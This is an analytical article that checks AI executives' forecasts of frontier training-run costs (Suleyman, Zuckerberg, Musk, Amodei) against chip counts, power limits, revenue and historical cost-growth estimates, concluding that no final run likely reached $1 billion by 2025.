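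Suleyman repeated this theme in a talk to the Economic Club of New York (2023) on 12 October. He said each generation of models used ten times as much computing as the last. Inflection would produce "a GPT5" in the spring, ten times larger than "the previous model", by which he may have meant GPT-4 or Inflection's own. Within five years, he said, companies would train models at least 10,000 times larger than GPT-4, which he thought people could predict "with very high certainty". He also said GPT-4 used ten times as much computing as GPT-3, but independent estimates put the figure at nearly seventy times.

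He gave the club no price for a training run, so the table converts his multiples to dollars in two ways. The first multiplies the $100 million that people associate with GPT-4. The second multiplies $30 million, which is what repeating GPT-4's run would cost on H100s at $2 an hour.

| Prediction | Multiple of GPT-4 | At GPT-4's price | On H100s at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, spring 2024 (if "the previous model" was GPT-4) | 10 | $1 billion | $300 million |
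| Inflection, by March 2025 | 100 | $10 billion | $3 billion |
| The industry, by September 2026 | 1,000 | $100 billion | $30 billion |
| The industry, by October 2028 | 10,000 | $1 trillion | $300 billion |

Better chips explain only part of the gap between the two prices. The $100 million probably includes experiments and staff, while the H100 price covers only the final run.

### The $10 billion run that Suleyman ruled out

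Applied to GPT-4's price, the multiples for 2025 and 2026 give exactly $10 billion and $100 billion. Suleyman would have rejected both prices. In the same interview with Wiblin, he said that people talked about a $10 billion training run and that "that math does not add up". He said such a run was "five years away, at least", which means September 2028 at the earliest. He didn't name anyone, but Patel had raised the same figure with Amodei a month before.

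Suleyman's reason was that he couldn't see how to fit $10 billion worth of training into six months. At $2 per chip-hour, $10 billion buys 5 billion chip-hours, and using them within six months would take about 1.1 million H100s. That is more than fifty times the size of Inflection's planned cluster, which was among the largest of its day. At $40,000 a chip, the equipment would cost about $46 billion. Suleyman had noticed that a cluster costs much more than a single training run, a distinction that is unclear in Amodei's forecasts, and he concluded that a $10 billion run was a long way off.

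Wiblin suggested that people might be confusing computing with cost, since a run with 100 times the computing needn't cost 100 times as much. Suleyman agreed in part, and said that each new generation of chips gave two to three times as much computing per dollar. GPT-4's chips were one generation older than the H100, so by his rule a run 100 times larger than GPT-4 would cost 33 to 50 times as much, or $3.3 billion to $5 billion if GPT-4 cost $100 million. Earlier in the conversation, Suleyman had said that Inflection would do a run of this size within 18 months, but he had just told Wiblin that multibillion-dollar runs were further away than people realised. The two statements conflict less if the starting price is the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues estimate for GPT-4's final run alone. The larger run would then cost $1.3 billion to $2 billion, which might still have used up everything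 Inflection had raised.

Suleyman's forecasts for the industry also conflict with his scepticism. A run 1,000 times larger than GPT-4 would cost less than $10 billion in 2026 only if two further generations of chips arrived in time. For the run 10,000 times larger, even three generations that each tripled the computing per dollar would reduce the cost only from $300 billion to $11 billion. Suleyman told the club that the increase might be as much as 100,000 times, which by the same calculation would cost about $110 billion. He had thought a $10 billion run was at least five years away, but a month later he implied that a $100 billion run was possible in five, probably without converting the increase in computing into dollars.

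The press focused more on the multiples Suleyman predicted than on cost. Future Timeline's *AI training models will be "1,000x larger in three years"* (2023) quoted the interview at length but left out his remark about $10 billion, the only place where he said what he thought a training run would cost.

### What Inflection could have trained

Suleyman told Wiblin that Inflection disclosed how many chips it had so that people could work out what it would be able to train by the following spring or summer. It had 6,000 H100s in operation, was adding 1,000 to 2,000 a month, and would have 22,000 by December. Adding 2,000 a month would bring the total to only 14,000 by New Year, so reaching 22,000 would require a large delivery near the end of the year.

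Even if all 22,000 H100s had arrived on time, a training run ten times larger than GPT-4's would have taken about nine months, so Inflection couldn't have finished one by spring. A run 100 times larger than GPT-4's would have taken more than seven years, and finishing it in 90 days would have required about 700,000 H100s. Inflection could have doubled the chips' peak speed by using numbers with fewer digits. That might have made the tenfold run possible by late spring, but the hundredfold run would still have taken nearly four years.

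Inflection was also short of money. The Next Platform's *The $1 Billion And Higher Ante To Play The AI Game* estimated in July 2023 that the equipment would cost about $1.35 billion, or $1.63 billion with the building, electricity and CoreWeave's profit. The higher figure was slightly more than Inflection had raised since its founding. Renting would spread the cost, but at $2 an hour for each GPU, the $1.3 billion Inflection raised in June would have covered less than three and a half years, even if none of it went to salaries.

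Suleyman's claim would fit if he meant 100 times Inflection's own first model. That model competed with GPT-3.5, and he put the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at a factor of five, so the target would have been about 20 times GPT-4. The planned cluster could have reached that in roughly 18 months of continuous training. This reading is a guess, and it contradicts his words, since he compared Inflection's future models with "the current frontier models".

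Inflection did not reach its target. In March 2024, a year before the 18 months were up, Suleyman left to run Microsoft's consumer AI business, and Simonyan and most of the staff went with him. Inflection then stopped competing to build frontier models. If the full cluster had started work in December as planned, it would have had time for about one 90-day training run before he left, roughly three times the size of GPT-4's. Even if he had stayed, Inflection would have needed many times more chips than it had announced to reach the target.

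## What did Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk predict?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI and Tesla, spent billions of dollars on chips in 2024. They often discussed this spending in public, but mostly in terms of chips, electricity and yearly budgets. Neither seems to have predicted what a single training run would cost in a particular year, although the title of one podcast episode makes it look as if Zuckerberg did.

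### The $10 billion model in the title

In April 2024, Zuckerberg discussed Llama 3, the latest of the models that Meta let anyone download, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. The full title of the episode, *Mark Zuckerberg*, includes the words "$10B models", but Patel introduced the figure. More than an hour in, he asked whether Meta would give away a $10 billion model if tests showed that it was safe. Zuckerberg said it would, as long as that helped Meta. When Patel pressed him, he said Meta would have to evaluate the question as time went on. He didn't say that Meta would train such a model, or when anyone might. Patel had also introduced the figure in his interview with Amodei eight months earlier, which people associate with $10 billion models too.

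Zuckerberg's figures were larger and vaguer. He thought it was worth investing "$10Bs or $100B+" in infrastructure, assuming models would keep improving. Later he said Meta would spend "tens, or a hundred billion dollars or more over time". He was explaining why releasing models for free could pay off. If outside developers found a way to run them 10% more efficiently, Meta would save billions. That total therefore includes inference, which Meta does a lot of because billions of people use its apps, so it is almost no help in estimating the cost of a training run.

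Zuckerberg was also less sure than Amodei that the growth would continue. He said nobody in the industry could promise that scaling would go on at the same rate. Even if it did, he expected companies to run short of energy before investing stopped being worthwhile. Chips had become easier to get, but power plants and transmission lines need permits and take years to build. Most data centres then drew 50 to 100 megawatts, and a big one perhaps 150. He said a data centre of one gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, was "only a matter of time but it's not going to be next year". When Patel asked whether a trillion dollars would solve the problem, Zuckerberg answered that the constraint was time.

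Zuckerberg's forecast about electricity also implies a limit on the cost of training runs, though he didn't draw that conclusion. Patel and Nishball estimated that 100,000 H100s need a little over 150 megawatts, so a gigawatt can power about 650,000 of them. Renting that many for 90 days at $2 an hour each would cost $2.8 billion. A $10 billion run of the same length would need 2.3 million H100s and about 3.5 gigawatts. If Zuckerberg was right that nobody would have even one gigawatt in 2025, nobody could do a $10 billion run that year, at least on H100s in one place. In the same month, Amodei told Ezra Klein to expect training runs costing $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

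### Did energy run short before money?

Zuckerberg was right that no gigawatt training cluster would be running in 2025. The largest known cluster in March of that year, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, needed about 300 megawatts, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Meta was building a one-gigawatt cluster, Prometheus, in Ohio, but planned to switch it on in 2026. In January 2026, Musk announced that xAI's second site, Colossus 2, was running as the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Epoch AI concluded from satellite images of the cooling equipment that the site could support only about 350 megawatts at that point.

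Zuckerberg's claim that energy would become a constraint before capital is harder to judge. *Meta Superintelligence*, a July 2025 SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), described how Meta was getting power for Prometheus. The local grid couldn't supply enough, so Meta and a gas company were building two 200-megawatt gas plants on site, much as xAI had brought in gas turbines at Memphis. To save construction time, Meta was also putting chips in tents without backup generators, and it might have to stop some work on the hottest days of summer. It was linking several sites with a very fast network rather than waiting for a single site with enough power. In 2024 Zuckerberg had said it was "a big question" whether that would work.

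A company that puts its chips in tents is plainly short of time and power, not money. But spending money did avoid much of the delay, which Zuckerberg's answer to Patel had seemed to rule out. Chips also remained scarcer than he expected, judging by OpenAI's shortage in early 2025. Energy was one of several constraints that slowed the largest clusters, and it probably delayed them by months.

### The tenfold increase promised for Llama 4

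Zuckerberg came closest to predicting the cost of a run in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. In a Bloomberg interview carried by Daily Maverick's *Zuckerberg Aims to Rival OpenAI, Google With New Llama AI Model* (2024), he said the Llama 3 models had taken "hundreds of millions of dollars" of computing to train and future models would take "billions and many billions of dollars of compute", but he gave no year. He also thought there was a meaningful chance that many companies, presumably including Meta, were building too much, but he considered building at that pace rational because falling behind would be worse.

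Meta reported that the three versions of Llama 3.1 took 39.3 million H100-hours to train, which comes to $79 million at $2 an hour. Zuckerberg's figure of "hundreds of millions" is at least two and a half times that. It fits the development cost better, which would be $170 million or $310 million using Cottier and colleagues' multipliers of 2.2 and 4. The "billions" he expected next were probably development costs too.

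A week later, Zuckerberg told investors on a call that Llama 4 would likely need "almost 10x more" computing than Llama 3, and that later models would need still more (Goldman, 2024, *Meta's AI spending spree is just fine with Wall Street*). He said it was hard to predict how computing needs would change over several generations of models, but he would rather build capacity too early than too late. In October he told investors that Meta was training the Llama 4 models on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s.

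This counts as a forecast because it names a model and a quantity. Training the largest version of Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the speed Meta later achieved, ten times that compute would take about 270 million H100-hours and cost roughly $540 million.

Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025. It released two models, Scout and Maverick, and described a much larger one, Behemoth, that was still in training. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Behemoth has nearly two trillion parameters, but it uses only 288 billion of them for any one token, and only those count towards the cost of training. The data mix held more than 30 trillion tokens. The usual approximation gives:

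6 × 288 billion parameters × 30 trillion tokens ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about 1.4 times the figure for Llama 3.1. Meta reported using 32,000 chips at 390 trillion operations a second each. At that speed the run would take 37 million chip-hours, or 48 days, and cost about $74 million. Behemoth may have been trained on more text than this. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis believe it needed substantially more than Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, apparently three to four times as much. But even 60 trillion tokens would bring the total to less than three times the figure for Llama 3.1.

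Zuckerberg's forecast would be roughly right if by "Llama 3" he meant the 70-billion-parameter model from April 2024, since Behemoth took about eight times as much computing as that model. This reading seems unlikely, because he was speaking eight days after releasing the 405-billion-parameter version and had just called Llama 3 competitive with the most advanced models.

The two models that Meta did release cost far less to train. The model card reproduced in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* lists a combined 7.38 million H100-hours for them, which would cost about $15 million at $2 an hour.

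Meta never released Behemoth. In May 2025, Nusca, in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that engineers were struggling to improve the model enough and that its release had slipped to the autumn or later. By July, Meta had finished training it but was holding it back because of poor results, and the teams working on it had stopped running tests, according to a *New York Times* report summarised by Analytics India Magazine. Lockwood, in *Llama 4*, records it as abandoned before release. Meta did use Behemoth's outputs to train Maverick.

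Patel and colleagues attribute Behemoth's failure to design and data problems, not to a shortage of energy or capital. To save memory, Meta had the model process text in fixed blocks, so the start of each block was processed without access to most of the preceding text. Partway through the run, Meta also changed how the model assigned tokens to its specialised parts, and switched to a new collection of web text that the team had trouble cleaning. Meta expected to own 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, more than ten times as many as Behemoth used. It could have afforded a much larger run, but with the same faults that run would also have failed and cost more.

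### Gigawatts and hundreds of billions

Three weeks after the Llama 4 announcement, Zuckerberg gave two interviews that people sometimes cite for the cost of training runs. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, it was the interviewer who mentioned spending billions of dollars to train a model. Zuckerberg guessed that training runs would be on gigawatt clusters "in the next couple of years" and that some companies would drop out as costs rose. He was already planning Meta's finances on the assumption that nobody would share the cost.

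Zuckerberg used a similar phrase himself in his second conversation with Patel, also titled *Mark Zuckerberg*, when he defended a clause in Llama's licence that requires the largest companies to negotiate with Meta before using the models. He argued that this was reasonable to ask if Meta was "spending many billions of dollars training these models". By the calculation above, the final runs for all three Llama 4 models together cost less than $100 million, so he must have been counting much more than those runs, perhaps including the clusters themselves.

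The guess about gigawatt clusters is more useful. A 90-day run on a gigawatt of H100s would cost $2.8 billion, as calculated above. Newer chips cost more per watt. OpenAI's figures for Stargate imply $50 billion per gigawatt, so a run costing a ninth as much as its cluster would cost about $5.6 billion. The guess was made in April 2025, so its "a couple of years" ends in spring 2027.

That summer, Zuckerberg cited even larger sums in an interview with The Information, which Siegler quotes. He justified enormous pay for researchers by comparing it with "spending hundreds of billions of dollars on compute" and building several gigawatts of clusters. This spending is a capital cost. SemiAnalysis expected the first phase of one of the clusters, Hyperion in Louisiana, to exceed 1.5 gigawatts by the end of 2027. Meta released its next model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, a year after a version of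 Llama that Fortune (2026) described as widely panned.

### Musk's price of admission

Musk gave his figures as yearly spending. On a Tesla earnings call in July 2023, he said the company would spend well over $1 billion over the following year on Dojo, its supercomputer for training self-driving software. Data Center Dynamics quotes him as saying that anyone who wanted to copy Tesla would "need to spend billions of dollars on training compute".

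On 26 January 2024, Musk posted on X that being competitive in AI required "at least several billion dollars per year at this point". He was replying to news that Tesla would spend $500 million on a supercomputer in New York State. Musk remarked that $500 million bought only 10,000 H100s, or $50,000 for each chip with its share of the system. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Compares Staying Competitive In AI Space* reproduces the post.

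In April 2024, Musk raised the minimum he had given in January for competing in AI. He wrote that Tesla would spend about $10 billion that year on training and inference combined, and that "any company not spending at this level, and doing so efficiently, cannot compete". Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk spent roughly $10 billion on AI training hardware in 2024* casts doubt on whether Tesla spent that much. The $10 billion in its headline covers both Tesla and xAI and comes from Sawyer Merritt, a Tesla investor also quoted in Digital Trends' *Elon Musk reportedly will blow $10 billion on AI this year*. Merritt expected Tesla to have the equivalent of 85,000 H100s by December. At Musk's figure of $50,000 each, those would cost about $4.3 billion, so the chips in Tesla's cars would have had to account for the rest of Tesla's $10 billion.

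The January figure has held up well, since OpenAI and Anthropic were clearly competitive while spending an estimated $4 billion to $5 billion a year on R&D compute. The April figure looks too high for that time, though it included inference and the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic don't. xAI soon passed both figures. In June 2025 Bloomberg reported that xAI was losing $1 billion a month and would be about $13 billion short over the year, mostly because of data centres and chips. Musk called this "nonsense", according to heise online's *One billion US dollars per month*, but doesn't appear to have offered another number.

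None of this gives the price of a run, which may take only a small share of a yearly budget.

### Musk's chip counts

Musk was more precise about chips. In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, who interviewed Amodei two months later, that xAI's Grok 2 model needed about 20,000 H100s for training and that Grok 3 would need 100,000. In July he promised Grok 3 by the end of the year. He also predicted larger clusters and gave dates for most of them.

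| Forecast | Capital cost it implies | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April and July 2024: 100,000 H100s for Grok 3, with the model out by the end of 2024 | $4 billion to $5 billion | xAI announced the full cluster in September 2024 and released Grok 3 in February 2025 |
| September 2024: 200,000 chips "in a few months" | $8 billion to $10 billion at the same rates | xAI had them by March 2025; *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the hardware at $7 billion |
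| June 2024: probably about 300,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips in summer 2025 | $9 billion to $12 billion for the chips alone | In July 2025 Musk reported 230,000 chips in use, of which 30,000 belonged to the newer generation |
| July 2025: the equivalent of 50 million H100s within five years | $2 trillion at $40,000 each, probably much less as chips improve | Due in July 2030 |

xAI built the first cluster quickly, in 122 days by its own account. The Information had reported in May 2024 that Musk was telling investors to expect it by autumn 2025. The model came about seven weeks late. Musk clearly missed his prediction of 300,000 newer chips by summer 2025, although he had said only "probably". That summer he announced 550,000 of them for Colossus 2, with the first batch due to start within weeks.

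Musk doesn't seem ever to have given a date for a $1 billion or $10 billion run. His forecast for Grok 3 comes closest, because he named both a model and a chip count, which allow a rough cost estimate. The earlier example of a 90-day run came to $430 million. To reach $1 billion, xAI would have had to use all 100,000 chips on that run for almost seven months. Epoch AI later estimated that training the next model, Grok 4, cost about $490 million.

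### Which claims can be scored?

Neither Zuckerberg nor Musk made a prediction that can be scored on both a stated price and a stated date. Four of their claims can be converted into prices, but only by assuming rental rates and the length of a training run, which neither man gave.

| Claim | Deadline | Price of a run | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, July 2024: "billions and many billions" for future models | None | Above $1 billion, if he meant a run | No date on which it could fail |
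| Zuckerberg, July 2024: almost ten times Llama 3's computing for Llama 4 | Llama 4, April 2025 | About $540 million | Missed: about $74 million for Behemoth |
| Musk, July 2024: Grok 3, on 100,000 H100s | End of 2024 | About $430 million | Cluster on time, model seven weeks late |
| Zuckerberg, April 2025: training runs on gigawatt clusters | About April 2027 | $2.8 billion to $5.6 billion | Still open |

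The two forecasts whose dates have passed imply training runs costing roughly half a billion dollars each. In the same months of 2024, Amodei was saying that some models then in training cost about $1 billion. Meta and xAI were building two of the largest clusters in the world, but the runs their leaders planned for them would have cost about half as much as Amodei's figure, though he may have been counting more than the final run.

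## Why did they expect the price to rise tenfold a year?

None of the company leaders published a derivation of the tenfold rate. Amodei came closest to explaining it, in interviews between 2023 and 2026. He argued that models improve predictably as training runs get larger, and that better models bring in more revenue. In his account, that revenue and investors' money pay for the next run, and rivals make it dangerous to stop. Suleyman and Zuckerberg relied on parts of this argument, though neither said that the price would rise tenfold every year. The argument gives good reasons to expect prices to rise, but much less reason to expect a particular rate.

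### From scaling laws to spending

Scaling laws are measured patterns in how a model's prediction error falls as computing, data and model size grow. Amodei co-wrote an influential paper on them in 2020, while he was at OpenAI. He describes the returns as logarithmic, which means that each tenfold increase in computing brings roughly the same improvement. Going from a $100 million run to a $1 billion run should help about as much as going from $1 billion to $10 billion. A company that wants steady progress therefore has to keep multiplying its spending. This explains why the forecasts come in multiples, but not why each tenfold step should take one year, since the same law would hold if each step took three.

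At the a16z event in August 2023, Amodei added a rule of thumb: if computing grows by a factor of n, the data and the model should each grow by the square root of n. A run with ten times the computing then produces a model only about 3.2 times as large. Larger models cost more to run, so the cost of each answer rises too, but by far less than the tenfold increase in the one-time cost of training.

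The link from better models to revenue is weaker, because scaling laws measure errors in predicting text, and no comparable law relates those errors to what customers will pay. In mid-2025 Amodei explained the link on Cheeky Pint, an interview series hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. He described a hypothetical company that spends ten times more on training and improves its model from the level of a smart undergraduate to that of a smart PhD student. A pharmaceutical company, Amodei said, would often consider the better model worth about ten times as much. He suggested that each improvement opens up much more valuable uses, but he presented this as what Anthropic had seen "empirically so far".

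Anthropic's own sales closely fitted Amodei's account. Revenue went from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024, and past $4 billion by the middle of 2025. But Epoch AI found that after each company reached $1 billion in annualised revenue, Anthropic's grew tenfold a year and OpenAI's only 3.4-fold. OpenAI was scaling up its models too, so scaling doesn't automatically bring tenfold revenue growth. Most of Anthropic's growth also came after August 2023, so it can't have been the basis for Amodei's first forecast.

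Competition pushes companies to keep training larger models. On Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Amodei said that a company that served its current models and never trained another would fall behind and lose its customers. Buying too little computing can also hurt a company. In April, Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reported that Anthropic's usage limits and outages were pushing some business customers to competitors. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reported that OpenAI was advertising its lead in computing to investors. But competition only gives companies a reason to keep up with each other, and they would have the same reason if they were all growing threefold a year instead of tenfold.

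### Each model as a separate business

Collison asked Amodei how a company could keep paying for larger models while it was losing money. Amodei answered with an example he called "cartoonish". A company trains a model for $100 million in 2023, and the model earns $200 million in 2024. In 2024 the company also trains a $1 billion model, which earns $2 billion in 2025. In 2025 it spends $10 billion on the next one.

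| Year | Revenue from the previous model | Spending on the next model | Company's result | Eventual profit on the model trained that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None | $100 million | Loss of $100 million | $100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | Loss of $800 million | $1 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | Loss of $8 billion | Not yet known |

The company's losses grow roughly tenfold each year, although both models that have reached the market earned twice what they cost. This happens because an ordinary profit-and-loss account sets the revenue from a small model against the cost of a much larger one. Amodei instead treats each model as a venture and compares its cost with the revenue it later earns.

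These figures are an example, not a report of what Anthropic spent, though they match the predicted tenfold increases exactly. When Amodei gave the same example in July 2025 on Big Technology Podcast's *AI's Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism*, he said that he was not claiming the numbers for Anthropic. Anthropic spent an estimated $4.1 billion on all its R&D compute in 2025, less than half the $10 billion in the example.

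A little algebra shows how much the example depends on investors. If the model on sale cost C, earns r times its cost, and has a successor that costs g times as much, then:

company's result for the year = (r − g) × C

With Amodei's figures, a model earns twice what it cost (r = 2) and its successor costs ten times as much (g = 10), so the company loses eight times the cost of the model it is selling. Revenue covers a fifth of the successor's cost, and investors have to provide the rest. If costs rose by a factor of 2.4 a year instead, the same revenue would cover 83%. After one more tenfold increase, a model would cost $100 billion in 2026. Revenue would be $20 billion, so investors would have to provide $80 billion in a single year. Anthropic had raised a little under $20 billion in its entire history by July 2025.

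Amodei's example shows why large losses needn't mean that the business is failing, but he assumed the tenfold rise in costs rather than explaining it. Revenue alone could pay for that growth only if each model earned ten times its cost within about a year.

The 2025 version also left out the cost of inference, which Amodei included in February 2026. In his example, a model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion after training and inference, while the company spends $10 billion on its successor. The $3 billion left after paying for inference would cover 30% of the successor's cost. Actual inference costs are hard to estimate from outside the company. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) examined the economics of OpenAI's GPT-5 in *Can AI companies become profitable?* and had to raise their estimate of its inference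 costs within six weeks of publication.

Patel's more basic objection was that a company that stopped training would make a profit for perhaps two months, then lose its margins because it no longer had the best model. If he is right, the cost of training the next model is partly a cost of staying in business, and leaving it out makes each model look too profitable. Amodei accepted that training the next model was part of running such a company, but he expected the problem to ease once companies were spending about as much on each new model as on the last, since "at some point you run out of money in the economy".

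He had described a worse outcome to Collison, in which models stop improving and the company has spent heavily on one that brings in no extra revenue. On the Big Technology Podcast, he put the chance that models would stop improving within two years at 20% to 25%. If costs grow tenfold with each model, the last one costs about nine times as much as all the earlier ones combined, so a company that trains one model too many loses most of what it has spent on training.

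### Tenfold growth against the record

Cottier and colleagues estimated that the amortised cost of final training runs grew 2.4 times a year. They fitted a line through the logarithms of these costs for models that were among the ten most compute-intensive at their release. The 95% interval is 2.0 to 3.1, and a later version of the paper gives a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Using rental prices instead gave nearly the same rate, 2.5, but leaving out models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost is less certain, raised the rate to about 3.

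The time needed to multiply a price by M at a yearly growth factor of g is log M ÷ log g. Starting from $100 million in 2023:

| Yearly growth | Years to $1 billion | Years to $10 billion | Years to $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (low end of the 95% interval) | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 2.4 (central estimate) | 2.6 | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| 3.1 (high end) | 2.0 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| 10 (the tenfold ladder) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

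Starting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, growth at the historical rate would lead to a $1 billion model in late 2025, a $10 billion model in mid-2028 and a $100 billion model in early 2031. After three years, tenfold annual growth would bring the cost to $100 billion, more than seventy times the $1.4 billion or so reached at the historical rate.

Cottier and colleagues started from $40 million, their lower estimate for GPT-4's final run. Starting from that figure delays every step by about a year. They projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They also noted that Amodei's figure for 2024 was ahead of the historical trend, though they assumed he meant an amortised cost, which he hadn't said.

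Later estimates are also well below tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* still put the growth in training costs at 2.4 times a year in September 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts it at 3.5 times a year, perhaps because it concentrates on more recent models. At that rate, reaching $100 billion would take five and a half years. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart based on Epoch AI's database shows that the cost of the most expensive run rose only about tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, or about doubled each year. That figure may be too low, since companies have become more secretive and the database can't include the cost of runs that outsiders can't estimate.

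### Reasons to expect a break

The historical trend is a weak objection to these forecasts because the conditions behind it had changed by 2023. Until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, developers were spending mostly on research and earning little revenue. Afterwards they had a product that people would pay for and investors who wanted to fund it. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Amodei made his first forecast in the middle of that surge, when a tenfold jump for the largest runs must have seemed much less strange than it does against the trend since 2016.

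The price of the largest run can also grow faster than the industry for a while, because a company can take a larger share of the world's chips and devote a larger share of its own chips to one run. Final runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, so OpenAI could in principle have made one roughly ten times more expensive without a larger budget, by giving up nearly all its other research.

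But a share can't exceed 100%, so increases like these can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips, measured by computing power, at the end of 2025, when the world's total was tripling each year. If the two companies had started from 20% and grown tenfold a year, they would have needed every AI chip in the world within about 16 months. OpenAI's computing power actually grew about fourfold a year. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies have no more chips to take over from others, even fourfold growth would require the world's spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year, starting from about $1 trillion.

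### What slows the growth down

Logarithmic returns are a reason to multiply budgets, but also a reason to stop. Going from $100 million to $1 billion costs an extra $900 million, while going from $10 billion to $100 billion costs an extra $90 billion for a similar improvement, so each extra dollar buys a hundredth as much. The larger step makes sense only if its commercial value is also about a hundred times greater. Amodei made this argument in 2026, when Patel asked why a company wouldn't put far more than half of its computing into training. In his example, a company that spends $100 billion a year on computing raises training's share from 50% to 70%. The extra $20 billion makes the run 1.4 times as large, but the company might do better to spend it on serving customers or hiring engineers. Patel replied that even a small improvement in a "genius" could be worth a lot.

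Supplies of chips and power also can't grow as fast as spending projections. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. So if costs rose tenfold a year, a company would have to order equipment for a model a hundred times as expensive as its current one before it knew how the current one would sell. In April 2026 the head of a cloud company said that all the power available through that year was already taken, Tech Brew reported. The largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026 and still couldn't meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

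Data centres have grown faster than earlier researchers expected. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, extrapolated that the largest clusters would need about a gigawatt by 2029, but the largest data centres were already approaching that in late 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. That is very fast for heavy construction, but only a third of the tenfold rate.

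Money may be less of an obstacle than Cottier and colleagues thought when they called investment a key potential bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Companies may still be unwilling to take the risk. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic had about $10 billion in annualised revenue at the start of 2026, and that tenfold annual growth would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. He said he couldn't buy computing on that assumption, because he had to order it one or two years ahead. If he did, and revenue reached only $800 billion or grew only fivefold a year, the company would go bankrupt. He therefore planned for slower growth than the trend, even though Anthropic's sales had followed it for three years. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth in Anthropic's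 compute spending at fourfold a year.

Companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, which leaves fewer for final training runs. Amodei explained that a company chooses how much computing to buy, but the share that goes to inference then depends on demand, and research "gets squeezed" when demand is higher than expected. Serving a successful model therefore brings in money for the next one but uses chips that could have trained it.

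Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, became a major part of training after the first forecasts. Amodei said in July 2025 that it was scaling up together with the older method of learning to predict text. Whether it raises the price of a run depends on what counts as part of the run. Denain and Wu include it in the final run, so by their definition it raises the price, especially because the model has to generate its own attempts, which uses chips inefficiently. If only the text-prediction stage counts, reinforcement learning shifts money away from the run.

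### What an executive knows that an analyst doesn't

Cottier and colleagues used models published up to the end of 2023. In April 2024, when Amodei told Ezra Klein that models costing close to $1 billion were in training, no public database could have included them. Data centres take so long to build that an executive's forecast for the next year rests partly on contracts the company has already signed. This is a good reason to give Amodei's statements about 2024 more weight than a trend fitted to older models. Cottier and colleagues also cited press reports of training costs, including his interview with Klein, as a sign that costs might reach $1 billion before 2027, so their projection and his claim are not fully independent.

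Executives also set part of the budget, so they can help make their forecasts come true. But Amodei controlled only Anthropic's budget, and Anthropic spent just $433 million on computing in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. His forecast of $1 billion models "from multiple players" depended on what competitors and investors did. Plans can also change after an executive announces them, as Inflection's and Meta's did.

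The advantage fades after about two years, because few contracts extend further than that. In 2023 or 2024, Amodei had little basis for predictions about 2027 except the scaling argument, which was available to everyone. By February 2026 he knew much more about construction for 2027. He told Patel that the industry was building perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing in 2026, that this amount was growing about threefold a year, and that each gigawatt cost $10 billion to $15 billion a year. Spending would then also grow about threefold a year, which is within the range that Cottier and colleagues had measured for training runs.

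## Did a training run cost $1 billion by 2024 or 2025?

No training run is likely to have cost $1 billion by 2024 or 2025. Among final runs from those years with a published cost estimate and method, the most expensive cost about half a billion dollars at most. In August 2023, Amodei expected several companies to have models "on the order of $1B" in 2024. That figure was too high by roughly a factor of two if he meant final runs, but close if he meant the whole cost of developing a model.

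### Grok 4, at about $490 million

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, at a cost of $490 million. It calculated the cost in two ways. First, it multiplied the chip-hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per hour. Second, it amortised the cost of the chips by using the pace of hardware improvement to estimate how long they would keep their value, charged the run for its share of that period, and added electricity at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The run consumed about 310 gigawatt-hours, so electricity accounts for $25 million to $62 million.

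Both methods gave $490 million, but both start from the same estimate of 246 million chip-hours, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Epoch AI based that estimate on details of Grok 3's training and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up for Grok 4. It warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. The amortised figure also depends on how fast chips lose value. At $40,000 a chip and the 32% annual depreciation that Cottier and colleagues' formula implies, the same run would cost about $400 million.

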